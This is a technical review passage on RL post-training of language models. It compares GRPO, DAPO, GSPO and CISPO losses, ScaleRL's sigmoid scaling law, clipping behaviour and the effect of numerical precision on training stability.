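$$R_C = R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is compute in GPU-hours, $R_C$ is the pass rate after that much training, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. The asymptote $A$ is the pass rate at which the curve levels off. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to achieve half of the total gain $A-R_0$, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

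The standard ScaleRL run has $A=0.610$, $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ and $B=1.92$. It reaches 90% of its gain when the fraction $1/(1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B)$ equals 0.9, which requires $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B=1/9$:

$$C = 2{,}542\times 9^{1/1.92}\approx 2{,}542\times 3.14\approx 8{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

By the same formula, the run makes about 70% of its gain in 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% in 16,000, but takes about 28,000 to reach 99%.

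Khatri and colleagues use $A$ to measure how good a method can get, and $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ to measure its efficiency. A method with a high $A$ and a large $C_{\text{mid}}$ looks poor in a short experiment but does better than its rivals in a long one. $B$ is an imperfect measure of efficiency because a higher $B$ raises the curve only after the midpoint. Before the midpoint, $C_{\text{mid}}/C$ is greater than 1, so raising $B$ lowers the curve.

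The largest run is good evidence for the sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. Its asymptote was 0.645, and the actual curve leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, predicted an asymptote of 1.0 from the same data, which would mean solving every problem. Most of the fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward rises quickly and doesn't yet follow the sigmoid.

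### The setup

The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on written solutions. It then trained on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each update used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 prompts. The model could use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution.

The researchers set aside 1,000 random Polaris problems to measure progress. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of them 16 times. The standard error from sampling is at most 0.4 percentage points, far smaller than in tests on 30 AIME problems. A run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model, so 16,000 GPU-hours took a little over eight days.

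The starting recipe was GRPO with DAPO's asymmetric clipping and without the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The horizontal axis shows GPU-hours, so the comparison includes the compute spent on rollouts that a recipe generates and discards.

### GSPO and CISPO

Besides DAPO's loss, the study tested GSPO and CISPO, which keep GRPO's group baseline but use the importance ratio differently.

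Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one importance ratio for a whole response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argued that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction for stale rollouts should too. Their ratio is

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO puts $s_i$ into PPO's clipped objective in place of the token ratio, so a response contributes either all of its tokens or none. Averaging makes $s_i$ stay very close to 1, and the clipping limits have to be correspondingly narrow. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit allows the probability of the whole answer to grow by a factor of $1.0004^{1000}\approx 1.49$. Khatri and colleagues print the ratio without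 the root, but the narrow limits they tested make sense only with it.

GSPO learned faster than GRPO with equal compute on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues tuned GRPO's clipping limits, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but they did not show repeated runs. A later experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) stopped weighting updates by the importance ratio but kept GSPO's rule for which responses to clip. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the clipping rule seems to matter more than the reweighting.

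CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling) takes the opposite approach and never drops a token. The Chinese AI company MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). In the form that ScaleRL uses, the objective for one group is

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},c)\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right].$$

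The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the weight a constant when the gradient is computed. The result is REINFORCE with each token weighted by its importance ratio, capped at $c$.

Suppose a token in a correct answer had probability 0.01 when the policy sampled it and now has probability 0.02, so its ratio is 2. That is above DAPO's upper limit of 1.28, so the token gets no gradient under DAPO, while CISPO gives its gradient a weight of 2. With a cap of 5, the weight stops growing once the probability reaches 0.05, but the token still contributes to the gradient. In a wrong answer, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 is below DAPO's lower limit and gets no gradient, while CISPO keeps lowering its probability with a weight of 0.5.

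Between the clipping limits, DAPO's term $\rho A$ has the gradient $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is the same as CISPO's. The two losses can therefore train a model differently only through tokens outside those limits, and the size of any difference depends on how many such tokens there are and how useful they are.

MiniMax had found these tokens useful. In its early GRPO runs, they included rare words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which clipping removed after the first of 16 updates per batch. On Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's training problems, *MiniMax-M1* reports that CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. MiniMax still used CISPO for a later family of models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

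### Changing one part of the baseline

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of the starting recipe at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours that they extended when training was stable. CISPO and GSPO both leveled off at much higher performance than DAPO's loss function. CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training, so the researchers chose it for ScaleRL.

A change in numerical precision, unrelated to the choice of optimizer, had an equally striking effect. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, which distorts the importance ratios. Following MiniMax, the team computed the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs. This raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61.

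Advantage normalization, a much-debated part of GRPO, made little difference. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not dividing them at all gave similar results. ScaleRL adopted batch normalization because it was marginally better and seemed theoretically sound, so it uses the same advantage rule as Lite PPO. A marginal difference in one set of curves adds little to the REINFORCE++ team's evidence for batch normalization.

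The remaining tests covered the handling of data:

- Averaging the loss over all tokens written for a prompt, and then over prompts, reached a higher asymptote than averaging within each response or over the whole batch.
- Dropping groups in which every rollout got the same reward also raised the asymptote. Unlike DAPO's dynamic sampling, this doesn't generate replacements.
- Permanently retiring a problem once the model had solved it at least 90% of the time raised the asymptote again.
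- Sending new weights to the generators after every update, even in the middle of an answer, reached about the same asymptote as alternating between sampling and updating, but with much less compute. This method is called PipelineRL.

These asymptotes are extrapolated from short runs. The researchers evaluate every 100 steps, or roughly every 150 GPU-hours, and discard the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 4,000 GPU-hours leaves about 17 points. With so few points and a curve that has not yet flattened, different combinations of the three fitted parameters can match the data about equally well.

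The baseline also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers hit the length limit. DAPO's loss with an upper limit of 1.26 stayed stable for about 5,000 GPU-hours, the precision fix for about 6,000 and CISPO for about 7,000. A run that is becoming unstable flattens early, which lowers its fitted asymptote $A$. Some of the gains in $A$ may therefore come from recipes staying stable for longer.

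### Removing one part of ScaleRL

The leave-one-out runs are a harder test. In each, Khatri and colleagues reverted one part of the finished recipe to its baseline version and retrained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the second half well. The table compares these results with those from the baseline.

| Change | Effect when added to the baseline | Effect when removed from ScaleRL |
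|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | much higher $A$ | $A$ within margin, $B$ falls from 2.01 to 1.77 |
| 32-bit output layer | $A$ rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | $A$ within margin |
| PipelineRL instead of alternating phases | similar $A$, much more efficient | $A$ within margin |
| Loss averaged per prompt instead of per response | higher $A$ | $A$ within margin |
| Batch instead of group normalization | little difference | $A$ within margin |
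| Dropping groups with identical rewards | higher $A$ | $A$ within margin |
| Forced end to long reasoning instead of a length penalty | not tested | $A$ within margin |

The margin is ±0.02. To set it, the researchers trained ScaleRL three times and found that the fitted $A$ varied by at most ±0.015.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. If they spanned the full 0.03, the standard deviation is about 0.018, and the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.025. A true difference of 3 points between two losses could easily go unnoticed, and most of the gaps between optimizers in the shared-codebase comparisons are smaller than that. The runs do rule out an effect as large as the 9-point effect of precision on the baseline. The spread across the variants is also no wider than expected from eight repeats of the same recipe.

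Because the asymptotes were similar, Khatri and colleagues refitted all the curves with one shared value of $A$ and compared their steepness, $B$. It was 2.01 for ScaleRL, which uses the CISPO loss, and 1.77 with DAPO's loss instead. If both curves had a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, reaching 90% of the gain would take about 7,600 GPU-hours with CISPO and 8,800 with DAPO, or 16% more. By 16,000 GPU-hours, the two pass rates would be less than one percentage point apart.

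Even this difference in efficiency is uncertain. The paper gives no margin of error for $B$, which it describes as difficult to estimate. Refitting the standard run with the shared asymptote moved its $B$ from 1.92 to 2.01. For the 100,000-hour run, $B$ was 1.70 or 1.56 depending on which part of the data was fitted. The gap of 0.24 between single runs is suggestive and agrees in direction with MiniMax's result, but it is not large compared with these shifts.

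### Why DAPO's loss fails in one test and not the other

Performance with DAPO's loss plateaued far below CISPO's in the baseline but almost matched it in ScaleRL. The most likely explanation is that the precision fix and the change of loss correct much of the same problem.

The losses differ only for tokens outside the clipping limits, and numerical errors push extra tokens past those limits. If the generator assigns a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer computes 0.013 from the same weights, the ratio is 1.3 even though the policy hasn't changed. When the answer is correct, DAPO discards that token, while CISPO keeps it with a slightly inflated weight. Computing the output layer at higher precision brings the ratio back toward 1, so DAPO keeps the token too.

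The asymptotes fit this account. With the precision fix at the output layer, the baseline reached 0.61 while still using DAPO's clipping, the same as the complete ScaleRL recipe with CISPO. One leave-one-out run replaced CISPO with DAPO's loss and another removed the precision fix, but none did both, which would be the direct test. The paper also doesn't report how many tokens DAPO clipped with and without the fix.

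The clipping threshold is the other part of the explanation. As DAPO's upper limit increased, the asymptote rose to a best range and then fell. Most settings in the study mainly affected how fast training progressed, but this one changed the performance it eventually reached. Khatri and colleagues chose 1.26 when they compared full recipes, slightly below DAPO's original 1.28. A poorly chosen limit can therefore make the loss itself look worse, and they acknowledge that a carefully tuned DAPO can reach a similar asymptote.

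CISPO needs much less tuning. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave nearly the same results. GSPO was also insensitive to its limits once they had the right order of magnitude, but the original paper's values worked poorly here, and the team had to make them about ten times as wide. CISPO's insensitivity to its cap is a practical reason to prefer it even if its ceiling is no higher, because a developer who can afford only one long run can't search for the right threshold.

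Stability is harder to judge. Several GSPO runs collapsed partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8B model but not Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug in their code and found none. Zheng and colleagues had presented GSPO as a fix for instability in mixture-of-experts models. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that CISPO can also make training unstable because it never drops tokens.

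The interaction also complicates the paper's comparison of complete recipes. ScaleRL reached an asymptote of 0.61, higher than recipes modeled on DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1. Of those four, the paper lists the precision fix only for MiniMax's, which was also one of the recipes that trained stably and followed their predicted curves. The GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. The poor results of the GRPO and DAPO recipes therefore reflect numerical precision as well as the optimizer.

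In this comparison, the team ran DAPO without dynamic sampling because generating replacement prompts would have left some GPUs idle. They instead used a larger batch of 1,280 rollouts and dropped groups with identical rewards. More than 768 rollouts usually remained, so the substitution gave DAPO a slight advantage, if anything.

### Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model

The researchers kept CISPO as the loss and changed other parts of the setup. The table gives the fitted parameters on the mathematics problems.

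| Change to ScaleRL | $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Batch size of 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 8 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 24 rollouts per prompt | 0.590 | 2.22 | 3,054 |
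| 32 rollouts per prompt | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |
| Llama-4 Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

The larger model raised the asymptote by 10 points, more than any change to the finished recipe did. It also passed the 8B model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that larger models learned more from the same compute and data, across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

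Longer answers and larger batches each raised the asymptote by 3.5 points, but they slowed learning so much that a study that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would have rejected both. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe has made 90% of its gain, while the run with longer answers has made only 34% of its own and the run with the larger batch 37%. These two runs need about 36,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours, respectively, to reach 90%.

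A difference of 3.5 points is outside the paper's margin of 2 but only about 1.4 times the standard error implied by its three repeats. The large-batch result is more secure than that suggests, because the team trained that version for 100,000 GPU-hours and the pass rate itself settled near 0.65. The paper applies its margin loosely. Going from 16 rollouts per prompt to 8 lowered $A$ by 2.5 points, which counts as a difference under the stated rule, but the paper describes the curves as essentially unchanged. That is a reasonable reading of single runs.

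The large-batch run is also relevant to DAPO's argument about entropy. Runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the larger batch scored much better on outside benchmarks. The level of entropy therefore did not predict which run would do better, though preventing an early collapse of entropy may still be necessary.

### What the runs didn't test

The held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves are smooth and $A$ measures how well a model learns Polaris-style mathematics. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out Polaris problems continued to rise. Khatri and colleagues report that ScaleRL's AIME scores improved steadily with compute, and a run on mathematics and code together also followed predictable curves. However, they ran their leave-one-out comparisons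 of the losses only on mathematics, so those comparisons would not show whether one loss generalizes better than another to other problems.

All the leave-one-out comparisons in the table used the same 8B model. Removing the 32-bit output layer did hurt performance when the team repeated that comparison on Scout, so a part that is redundant in a small model may be needed in a larger one.

No run included a critic. The paper uses "PPO-off-policy" to name a sampling schedule that alternates between generating rollouts and making several updates, without PPO's value model. The study therefore didn't test whether a well-trained critic raises the asymptote, as VAPO's results might suggest.

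*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a later study of how to allocate sampling compute, did include PPO. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 16 to 256 rollouts per problem and found that more rollouts worked better as compute grew, under PPO and CISPO as well as GRPO. But it reports PPO results on hard problems and CISPO results on easy ones, without much tuning of either, so we can't use them to rank the optimizers.

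The paper is also inconsistent about how much it matters how the system handles rollouts from an older policy. According to the abstract, the choice of off-policy method mainly affects efficiency and barely changes the asymptote. According to an appendix, PipelineRL's advantage over the alternating schedule extends to the asymptote, which very few choices affect. The measurements fit the abstract better. The two schedules reached similar asymptotes in the baseline, with PipelineRL slightly ahead, and the difference in the leave-one-out run was within the margin.

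### A rival law

A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a simpler law that has no ceiling:

$$R_C=R_0+B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

Under this log-linear law, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Several recent studies had used this form, partly because few training runs last long enough to reach a plateau.

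The two laws are hard to tell apart in the middle of a run. If $q$ is the fraction of the total gain a run has made, the sigmoid's slope against $\log C$ is $(A-R_0)\,B\,q(1-q)$. Between 30% and 70% of the gain, the factor $q(1-q)$ varies only from 0.21 to 0.25, so the curve is nearly a straight line. Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws as approximations from a simplified model of training, in which the policy gradually shifts toward reasoning strategies that work. The derivation covers only a limited range of compute and assumes a single training prompt.

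They tested the laws on Qwen3-14B, using GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits. One run used only mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, where each matched the average score almost perfectly, and then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

Neither law was consistently better. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law's straight line. The mixed run flattened, and the sigmoid better predicted its later scores on MATH500, AIME and a planning benchmark, while the log-linear law increasingly overestimated them. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the benchmark average, but less so for coding and planning.

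The fitted asymptotes were much less stable than the curves. On MATH500, the sigmoid for the mathematics run had an asymptote of 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same scores from the mixed run gave an asymptote of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating such values as long-run ceilings.

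Their runs were short, and their benchmarks were noisier than ScaleRL's 1,000 held-out problems. The warning therefore applies less to the runs of 16,000 GPU-hours or more, where Khatri and colleagues checked their forecasts by training further. It applies more to the short baseline runs, including those in which CISPO and GSPO appeared to have much higher ceilings than DAPO.

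## When optimizers diverge: stale samples and numerical mismatch

In ScaleRL's baseline runs, performance appeared to level off far lower with DAPO's loss than with CISPO's, although the two losses differ only for tokens whose importance ratio has left the clipping range. The choice of optimizer is therefore most likely to matter when many tokens leave that range.

### What remains when the ratio is 1

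For a single token, the gradient of the clipped objective is

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}\cdot\rho_t\cdot A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 if the token has passed its clipping limit and 1 otherwise. If the policy being updated is also the one that wrote the rollout, $\rho_t$ and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$ both equal 1. What remains is $A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is REINFORCE with whatever advantage the method uses.

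With one update per batch, the differences in ratios and clipping disappear, so GSPO has exactly the same gradient as GRPO, and CISPO has the same gradient as DAPO's loss. The methods can still differ in how they normalize advantages, average over tokens and choose prompts, and PPO still has its critic.

The ratio moves away from 1 for two reasons. Rollouts become stale when the trainer makes several updates per batch, or when the generator uses old weights. The sampling and training software can also assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights.

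### Two updates per batch against sixteen

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) tested staleness by training Qwen2.5 models with either two or 16 updates per batch of rollouts. The study first works out which tokens clipping affects. If an update shifts the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens by small random amounts, the ratio of a token with probability $\pi$ has a variance of about

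$$\text{Var}(\rho)\approx\kappa^2(1-\pi)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ reflects the size of the update. A fit to 54,173 tokens gave an exponent of 1.90, close to the predicted 2. By the formula, the ratio of a token with probability 0.1 has a standard deviation nine times as large as that of a token with probability 0.9. A single clipping range therefore removes mostly unlikely tokens. In the runs with 16 updates, DAPO clipped 35–50% of tokens with a probability below 0.4 but only 5–15% of those above 0.8.

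Unlikely tokens dominate the gradient when rollouts are fresh, but likely tokens dominate as the rollouts become stale and clipping removes more of the unlikely ones. This could explain why two earlier teams both reported gains despite giving nearly opposite advice. One team reduced the influence of unlikely tokens and used two updates per batch. The other used 16 updates per batch and trained only on tokens where the policy was uncertain, which are often unlikely ones.

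The table gives accuracy in percent with two and with 16 updates. HiTab is a set of questions about tables. ACPO, the study's own method, sorts tokens into five groups by probability and gives each group a clipping range that widens with the spread of its ratios.

| Task and model | DAPO, 2 → 16 | CISPO, 2 → 16 | ACPO, 2 → 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 73.3 → 74.4 | 74.3 → 55.1 | 75.7 → 76.3 |
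| HiTab, 3B | 44.3 → 44.0 | 43.9 → 44.8 | 45.5 → 46.4 |
| HiTab, 7B | 68.4 → 65.8 | 69.2 → 65.7 | 69.8 → 66.6 |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7B | 38.7 → 36.0 | 37.9 → 35.5 | 39.9 → 38.7 |

DAPO and CISPO are within one point of each other in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Countdown with 16 updates, where CISPO is 19 points behind even at its best checkpoint. Staleness can therefore cause a large gap between two optimizers, but in these runs it did so on only one task.

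CISPO's failure is surprising because it needed the least tuning in ScaleRL. Its cap on the ratio was about 1.45 here, compared with 4 to 8 in ScaleRL, so oversized weights are an unlikely cause. The study attributes the failure to CISPO never dropping a token. At one point in training, CISPO's gradient was about 33 times as large as that of standard clipped GRPO, and the gradient with no clipping was about 200 times as large.

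The mathematics runs varied the size and number of updates as well as staleness. Each update averaged over 640 rollouts in the setup with two updates per batch, but only 160 in the setup with 16 updates per batch. The second setup also made four times as many updates over the same 15 passes through the data. All three methods lost accuracy in the second setup, and noisier updates may explain some of the loss. A cleaner test would keep 640 rollouts per update and increase staleness by drawing a larger batch.

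ACPO's lead is also less clear than it looks in the table. On Countdown, raising DAPO's upper clipping limit to the highest value ACPO reached gave more than half of ACPO's improvement at both settings. The sample sizes in the study's significance tests match the number of answers per problem, so the tests measure evaluation noise rather than variation between training runs.

### When the experts change

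Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Even a tiny update to the weights can therefore swap one expert for another. The token's probability then comes from a partly different network, and its importance ratio can jump.

Zheng and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers. After one update, about 10% of the experts active for the same response were different. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats this as 10% of tokens, which understates how many tokens are affected. If each layer used only one expert per token and the changes were independent, $1-0.9^{48}$, or 99% of tokens, would pass through at least one different expert. Most of these changes presumably have very little effect on the token's probability.

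GRPO didn't converge normally on this model until Zheng and colleagues added *Routing Replay*, which stores the experts that the old policy used and sends the current policy's tokens through the same ones, so that both probabilities in the ratio come from the same subnetworks. Routing Replay uses extra memory and communication, and it can restrict what the model learns to do with its experts. GSPO, which uses one averaged ratio per response, trained stably without it. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar failure, in which a run with token-level ratios collapsed at step 10.

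*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) attributes GSPO's stability to averaging, which dilutes the effect of a few extreme tokens. Suppose routing changes double or halve the probabilities of 100 random tokens in a 1,000-token answer. A token-level ratio would be 2 or 0.5 for each of them. The averaged ratio would typically deviate from 1 by only

$$\frac{\sqrt{100}\times\ln 2}{1{,}000}\approx 0.007.$$

But a deviation of 0.007 is still far larger than GSPO's clipping limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 allow. In this example, GSPO would drop nearly half of the answers because of random routing changes. Averaging keeps the weights close to 1, but GSPO still can't reliably choose which answers to drop. That may be one reason Khatri and colleagues had to widen GSPO's limits about tenfold, though some of their GSPO runs still collapsed.

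The evidence that GSPO is superior is limited, because Zheng and colleagues developed it and present the results as training curves. The evidence for Routing Replay is more direct, because they trained GRPO with and without it. They made four updates per batch. With one update per batch, the old and current policies would be identical and would route tokens the same way, unless the sampling software routed them differently.

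### Same weights, different probabilities

The sampling and training programs produce different results because they do the same calculation in a different order and round differently. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced much of the resulting instability to the number format.

Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the digits of a number and 8 for its scale. The older FP16 has 10 bits for the digits and 5 for the scale, and the three extra digit bits make its rounding errors about eight times smaller. These errors accumulate over a response, and the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities for whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16. The format also rounds very small gradients to zero, but standard training libraries avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large number and dividing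 the gradients by it afterward.

Optimizers can also correct for the mismatch. One correction multiplies each token's gradient by the capped ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. Another uses a single ratio for the whole response and discards the response if the ratio exceeds 3. As usually implemented, both require an extra pass through the model, which adds about 25% to training compute.

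Qi and colleagues compared these methods on 1,460 MATH problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a reliable optimizer should approach 100% accuracy. Each batch had 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem, and the model was updated four times on each batch. They ran the test in two codebases, verl and Oat.

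In BF16, the optimizer made a large difference. GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat and then collapsed. With the token-level correction, it reached 82% and 88% before collapsing. GSPO trained longer than either before it collapsed. Only the version that discards whole responses remained stable, and it learned slowly, reaching 95%.

In FP16, the differences between the methods almost disappeared. A basic policy gradient with an importance ratio reached 99% and beat every BF16 method, including those designed to correct the mismatch. On AIME 2024, Qi and colleagues report 39% with FP16 and 34% with the stable BF16 method. GRPO scored slightly lower than the other FP16 methods on AIME 2024 but slightly higher on AIME 2025.

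Two further results support this explanation. First, training in BF16 was also stable when the sampler used 32-bit numbers, so BF16 in the trainer is not harmful by itself, though this combination made sampling nearly three times slower. Second, the model scored about the same in all three formats before any reinforcement learning, so FP16 doesn't simply produce better answers at test time.

The near-tie in FP16 is limited evidence that optimizers are equivalent. Once every method solves nearly all of the training problems, their scores can't show which is better. The methods also differed mainly in their ratios and clipping, because GRPO ran in its Dr. GRPO form, without the divisions by length and standard deviation. The result therefore provides little evidence about critics, normalization or loss aggregation.

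FP16 also improved stability in other settings, including runs with three optimizers on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and with DAPO on a 14-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues caution that very large models might exceed FP16's range. ScaleRL reduced the same mismatch by computing only the output layer in 32 bits, but Qi and colleagues cite earlier reports that this isn't always enough to prevent collapse.

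### Correct the ratio or limit the update?

The gradient formula uses the importance ratio as the weight $\rho_t$, to correct for the difference between the old and current policies, and in $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$, to stop updates that have gone too far. Two studies argue that the clipping is what keeps training stable.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives a derivation in which the source of the rollouts doesn't matter. Suppose the aim is to raise the reward while paying a penalty, with coefficient $\tau$, for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$. The best policy $\pi$ then satisfies the following equation for any two responses:

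$$R_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}=R_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Training can reduce the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all pairs in a group. At the first step, $\pi=\pi_t$, so the logarithms are zero and the update is proportional to the sum of $(R_i-\bar R)\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$, where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. This is REINFORCE with a group baseline, but the derivation doesn't require the responses to be sampled from $\pi_t$.

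A valid first step doesn't guarantee a good final policy. In the paper's example, an old policy samples three answers, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, at rates of 30%, 60% and 10%, so the mean reward is 0.58. Multiplying sampling rate by reward above the mean gives a push of 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 toward the second answer and only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 toward the best one. If training keeps using these samples, the policy converges on the second-best answer. Weighting by the importance ratio would correct this in principle by restoring the current policy's gradient, but the paper instead proposes limiting the size of updates or changing the weights of the samples.

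The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. In one setting, the trainer used rollouts that were 8 to 23 updates old. GRPO and two simpler versions learned almost identically with the same clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. One version omitted the division by the standard deviation, and the other also dropped the ratio as a weight. REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Widening the limits to 0.4 and 3.0 sped up learning without making it unstable, except in a stress test that used only rollouts from the initial policy.

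The weight has a small effect partly because most tokens that survive clipping have a ratio within the clipping limits. When those limits are 0.8 and 1.2, dropping the weight changes these tokens' gradients by at most about 20%. The weight can matter more when the limits are wider.

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the ratio's use in weighting and clipping by removing each separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown for 300 steps with two updates per batch. Removing the weight had little effect on GRPO, DAPO, GSPO or Dr. GRPO. Removing clipping made GRPO unstable but not Dr. GRPO, which ended with a reward of 0.73 without clipping and 0.74 with it.

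Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates in groups where nearly all answers agree. Not dividing by the standard deviation may therefore have made clipping unnecessary, at least for 300 steps. If so, the value of clipping depends on how the optimizer normalizes advantages.

Both studies concern the ratio between the trainer's current and old policies. Qi and colleagues tested corrections that use the ratio between the trainer and the sampler, and in BF16 the choice of correction determined which runs collapsed. Training may still need to account for this trainer-sampler ratio even if it doesn't need the current-to-old ratio as a weight.

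### Collapse with fresh rollouts

Zhang and colleagues also found that GRPO can collapse with a single update per batch. The model improved at first, then moved far from its starting policy and collapsed within 800 steps. Clipping had no effect because the ratio was always 1. With a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, the reward still fell to zero around step 900. A 1.5B model trained on mathematics also got much worse late in training.

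Their alternative, LGPO, skips any response whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86. The reasoning is that changing a token's probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the policy, measured by KL divergence, by at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For the same $\delta$, this is about 25 times as large at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.5$. LGPO was stable with one update per batch. Skipping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so it matters which responses are skipped, not just how many.

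However, the study reports no run at a different numerical precision. The trainer computes a ratio of exactly 1 because it compares its own probabilities with themselves, but the sampler may have used slightly different ones. Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch grew before every collapse they observed. Running single-update GRPO in FP16 would show whether it needs a limit on updates or only closer numerical agreement between trainer and sampler. Collapse is not inevitable with one policy update per batch, since Open-Reasoner-Zero trained stably that way, though with a critic and much larger batches.

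### Avoiding collapse and training a better model

The evidence that the choice of optimizer matters is much stronger for training stability than for the quality of the final model when no run collapses. Some methods collapsed or failed to converge where others trained stably.

A developer can often prevent these failures without changing the optimizer. Higher precision, Routing Replay and fewer updates per batch all bring the ratios closer to 1. If the hardware or the training system rules these out, the run can fail unless the optimizer tolerates larger deviations.

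Among stable runs, the gaps are usually small. When models were trained on mathematics with four updates per batch, LGPO's average over four benchmarks was 0.5 points above GRPO's on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 1.0 point above it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. These are single runs, so neither gap shows which method is better. LGPO was faster because it didn't need to recompute the old policy's probabilities. One pass through the data took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37.

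Heavier reuse of rollouts produced a larger difference. The table shows the final Countdown rewards from runs that all remained stable.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | LGPO | LGPO with GRPO's clipped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.76 | not tested |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

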